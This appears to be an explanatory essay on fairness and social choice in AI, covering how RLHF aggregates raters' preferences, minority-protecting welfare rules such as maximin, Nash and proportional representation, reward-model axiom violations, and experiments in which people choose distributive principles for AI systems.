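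Equal treatment can also hide that a system doesn't work. Narayanan reports that one tool for assessing job applicants on video gave much higher scores when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool might treat men and women identically and still demean both by making their prospects depend on performing well for a machine. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product's predictions are valid.

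Narayanan also argues that fairness metrics only appear to remove politics, since how strongly to correct an inequality is a question of values. The same criticism applies to the choice of α or Gini weights.

Rights to an explanation and an appeal are harder to provide when a system is still learning. The true explanation for a refusal may be that the system was experimenting, and the same applicant might succeed a week later. An appeal also requires someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Good procedures don't guarantee a good distribution, as the neighbourhoods' vote for A shows. But their value doesn't depend entirely on the result, especially for relational egalitarians such as Anderson, who could regard having a say as part of being treated as an equal.

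### How human feedback becomes a single reward

Engineers who train language models often choose a rule for combining people's preferences without noticing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In 2024, Reuel and Ma identified fairness in this kind of training as a research gap, and several groups have since worked on it.

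Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If raters actually hold different values, fitting one score to all their choices amounts to a voting rule. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. The standard reward model assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

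where r is an answer's score. To predict the 60 per cent correctly, it must score A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A language model that maximises the score will then always give answer A, and would do the same if the split were 51 to 49.

The penalty reduces this effect. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it will give A 60 per cent of the time with β = 1, 88 per cent with β = 5 and 98 per cent with β = 10. The minority's share therefore depends on a setting that engineers use to keep training stable.

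Favouring the majority does not always maximise total welfare. If the 60 raters hardly care which answer they get and the 40 who prefer B care a great deal, B gives the higher total, but a single choice from each rater may not show this.

With more than two answers, the majority's favourite may lose. Suppose C is a slightly clumsier rewording of B, and the 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C while the 40 rank them B, C, A. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, as the Borda count does. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so this could easily happen. One remedy is to give less weight to answers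 that resemble others, but the designer has to decide what counts as resemblance.

Engineers often record only the majority's verdict on each pair before training. A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first again, so this seemingly routine data cleaning can change whose preference prevails.

### How much welfare the method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons even satisfies people on average. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can avoid some loss in the worst case. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person choosing between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Even the best method may then achieve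 only about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility.

*Nash learning from human feedback* has the lowest worst-case distortion. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons against those of any other policy, and is unrelated to Nash welfare. When people's choices closely follow their utilities, the standard method's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as large. The standard method's distortion can grow exponentially when training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour. These are theoretical limits, so the losses in practice may be much smaller.

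A high average does not guarantee fairness to the minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when there are only two answers, Nash learning also gives the majority's answer every time, however small the majority.

### Rules that protect a minority

A designer can instead apply a welfare function to the raters themselves. If each of the 100 raters gets 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other, and we ignore the penalty, the rules give these results:

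| Rule | How often the model gives A | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted reward | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Nash welfare over raters | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

If each group counts as one beneficiary under Nash welfare, the model gives each answer half the time. Whoever defines the beneficiaries therefore influences the result as much as whoever picks the formula.

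*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups that the system has to discover. The algorithm assigns each rater to the group whose reward best predicts that rater's choices, updates the rewards, and repeats. It then trains the language model at each step for whichever group is doing worst. In the paper's tests, a single reward predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices when the two groups were the same size. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy dropped to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

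On three datasets, the maximin model's answers beat the original model's in 54 to 60 per cent of comparisons, judged by either group's preferences. A model trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one mixture won only 45 or 46 per cent when judged by the minority's preferences. However, the maximin model seems to have learned from groups of equal size. Its lead over a single-reward model trained on equal groups was 2 to 8 percentage points for the group that had been the minority. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results, so the evidence about real people is also indirect.

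Maximin also has a political drawback. It gives a group of three people with unusual tastes the same protection as a group of three thousand, and the designer decides in advance how many groups the algorithm looks for.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare when the system knows which party each rater belongs to. In their example, half the population values three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons end in ties, so a single reward cannot identify the middle answer as a compromise. If the system learns each party's reward separately, both maximin and Nash welfare choose the middle answer over either extreme. (The utilitarian sum is indifferent between all three, and an even lottery between the extremes would give both parties the same expected value as the compromise.)

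Their algorithm ranks policies by cautious estimates of each party's reward, and they prove limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The work is theoretical and takes as given the list of parties, their weights and which of their preferences count. It also assumes raters answer honestly, though a party might exaggerate if it knew the system favoured whoever seemed worst off.

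Kim and colleagues aim for *proportional* representation, under which the 60–40 split would produce A 60 per cent of the time. Their rule makes each answer's probability proportional to its worst result in any head-to-head comparison. In the example with the reworded answer, the worst results are 60, 40 and 0 per cent, so adding C no longer lowers A's probability.

They tested the rule on real preferences, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The standard method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 78 per cent of comparisons, but some people's favourite film had no chance of being recommended. The proportional rule's recommendations won only 60 per cent of comparisons, but each film's chance of being recommended was at least 49 per cent of the share of people who ranked it first. Their tests on language models used artificial preferences or raters simulated by GPT-4.1.

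A proportional rule fits matters of taste, such as films, better than matters of fact or safety. If 40 per cent of raters prefer a false answer, few people would want the model to give it 40 per cent of the time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system need not support every preference, but asks researchers to report who sets the limits and whether they suppress some populations more than others.

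### Axioms and real disagreement

Even when everyone prefers one answer to another, a reward model may not rank the preferred one higher, which violates Arrow's *unanimity* condition. Reward models calculate scores from features of an answer, so they cannot produce every ranking. For example, a reward that rises or falls steadily with length can never rank the middle-length answer of three first. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that the standard way of fitting a linear reward can violate unanimity. One formula has to fit all the comparisons at once, so it may get a unanimous judgement wrong in order to fit others better.

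Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, score answers with a formula and then add a separate correction to each score. They prove that the corrected scores can always respect unanimous judgements, and also majority judgements when these don't form a cycle. The corrections can't be applied to new answers, so a working system has to use the formula alone. On real judgements from individual raters, their formula violated these two axioms 16 per cent less often than the standard fit, so most of the violations remained.

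*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters of the same answer disagreed about 85 per cent of the time, and men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. In language models trained on the toxicity ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. This shows that how disagreement is handled matters with real people, but lower toxicity does not establish fairness between raters. Keeping every rating may also have reduced toxicity by giving the models more examples to learn from.

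A welfare function needs information that comparisons may not contain. If raters choose each of two answers equally often, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases, so it does not provide the information an egalitarian rule needs. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain conditions.

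Comparisons can also miss what raters think about fairness itself. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two people and two goods, in which each question asks who should receive one of the goods. An egalitarian rater wants each person to receive one good, but neither answer alone reveals this preference because it concerns both decisions together.

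### Asking people to choose the principle

Instead of inferring a rule from feedback, designers can ask people for one. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game. In five studies with 2,508 participants in total, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that helps a group harvest trees. Some members had fields full of trees and others had few. Participants could have the assistant maximise the group's harvest by working mainly where trees were plentiful, or have it help the worst-off members.

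Participants who did not know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who knew, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference, which supports Rawls's claim that the choice need not come from fear of a bad outcome. After learning their position, participants who had chosen without knowing it were more likely to stand by their choice, even when it was against their interests.

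The result supports maximin less strongly than it may seem, because participants had only two principles to choose from. In 1987 the political scientists Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey reported experiments in which groups chose from a longer list. Most groups preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximin attracted very little support. The participants in Weidinger and colleagues' studies may have wanted to protect the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. Their choices in a game also do not amount to consent by the people who would live with a real system.

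Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had a learning system design a rule for redistributing money and asked people to vote on it. Four players received unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and the rule determined what each player got back. Suppose one player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and another contributes both of their 2 coins. A libertarian rule pays in proportion to the number of coins contributed, so the first player gets two and a half times as much as the second. A liberal egalitarian rule pays in proportion to the share of their own money that each player contributed, so the second player gets twice as much as the first.

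The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these players. Finally, new human players tried the learned rule and a rival, and voted for one. The learned rule won a majority against the libertarian rule, the liberal egalitarian rule and an equal split of the fund. It mostly rewarded players for the share of their own money they gave, but paid almost nothing to those who gave less than about half.

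These votes show how popular a rule is among people who have experienced it, which is better evidence of acceptance than a designer's guess. But maximising votes does not require protecting a minority, and here the less wealthy players usually outnumbered the richest. The experimenters also chose the game, the rival rules and the use of majority voting, so the players could only choose between the rules they were offered.

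In Koster and colleagues' 2025 study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, the system again learned a rule for sharing resources, this time by maximising the players' total return. The rule was more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who failed to contribute. Because a neural network's rule is hard for players to understand or challenge, the researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain. Players preferred the explainable version.
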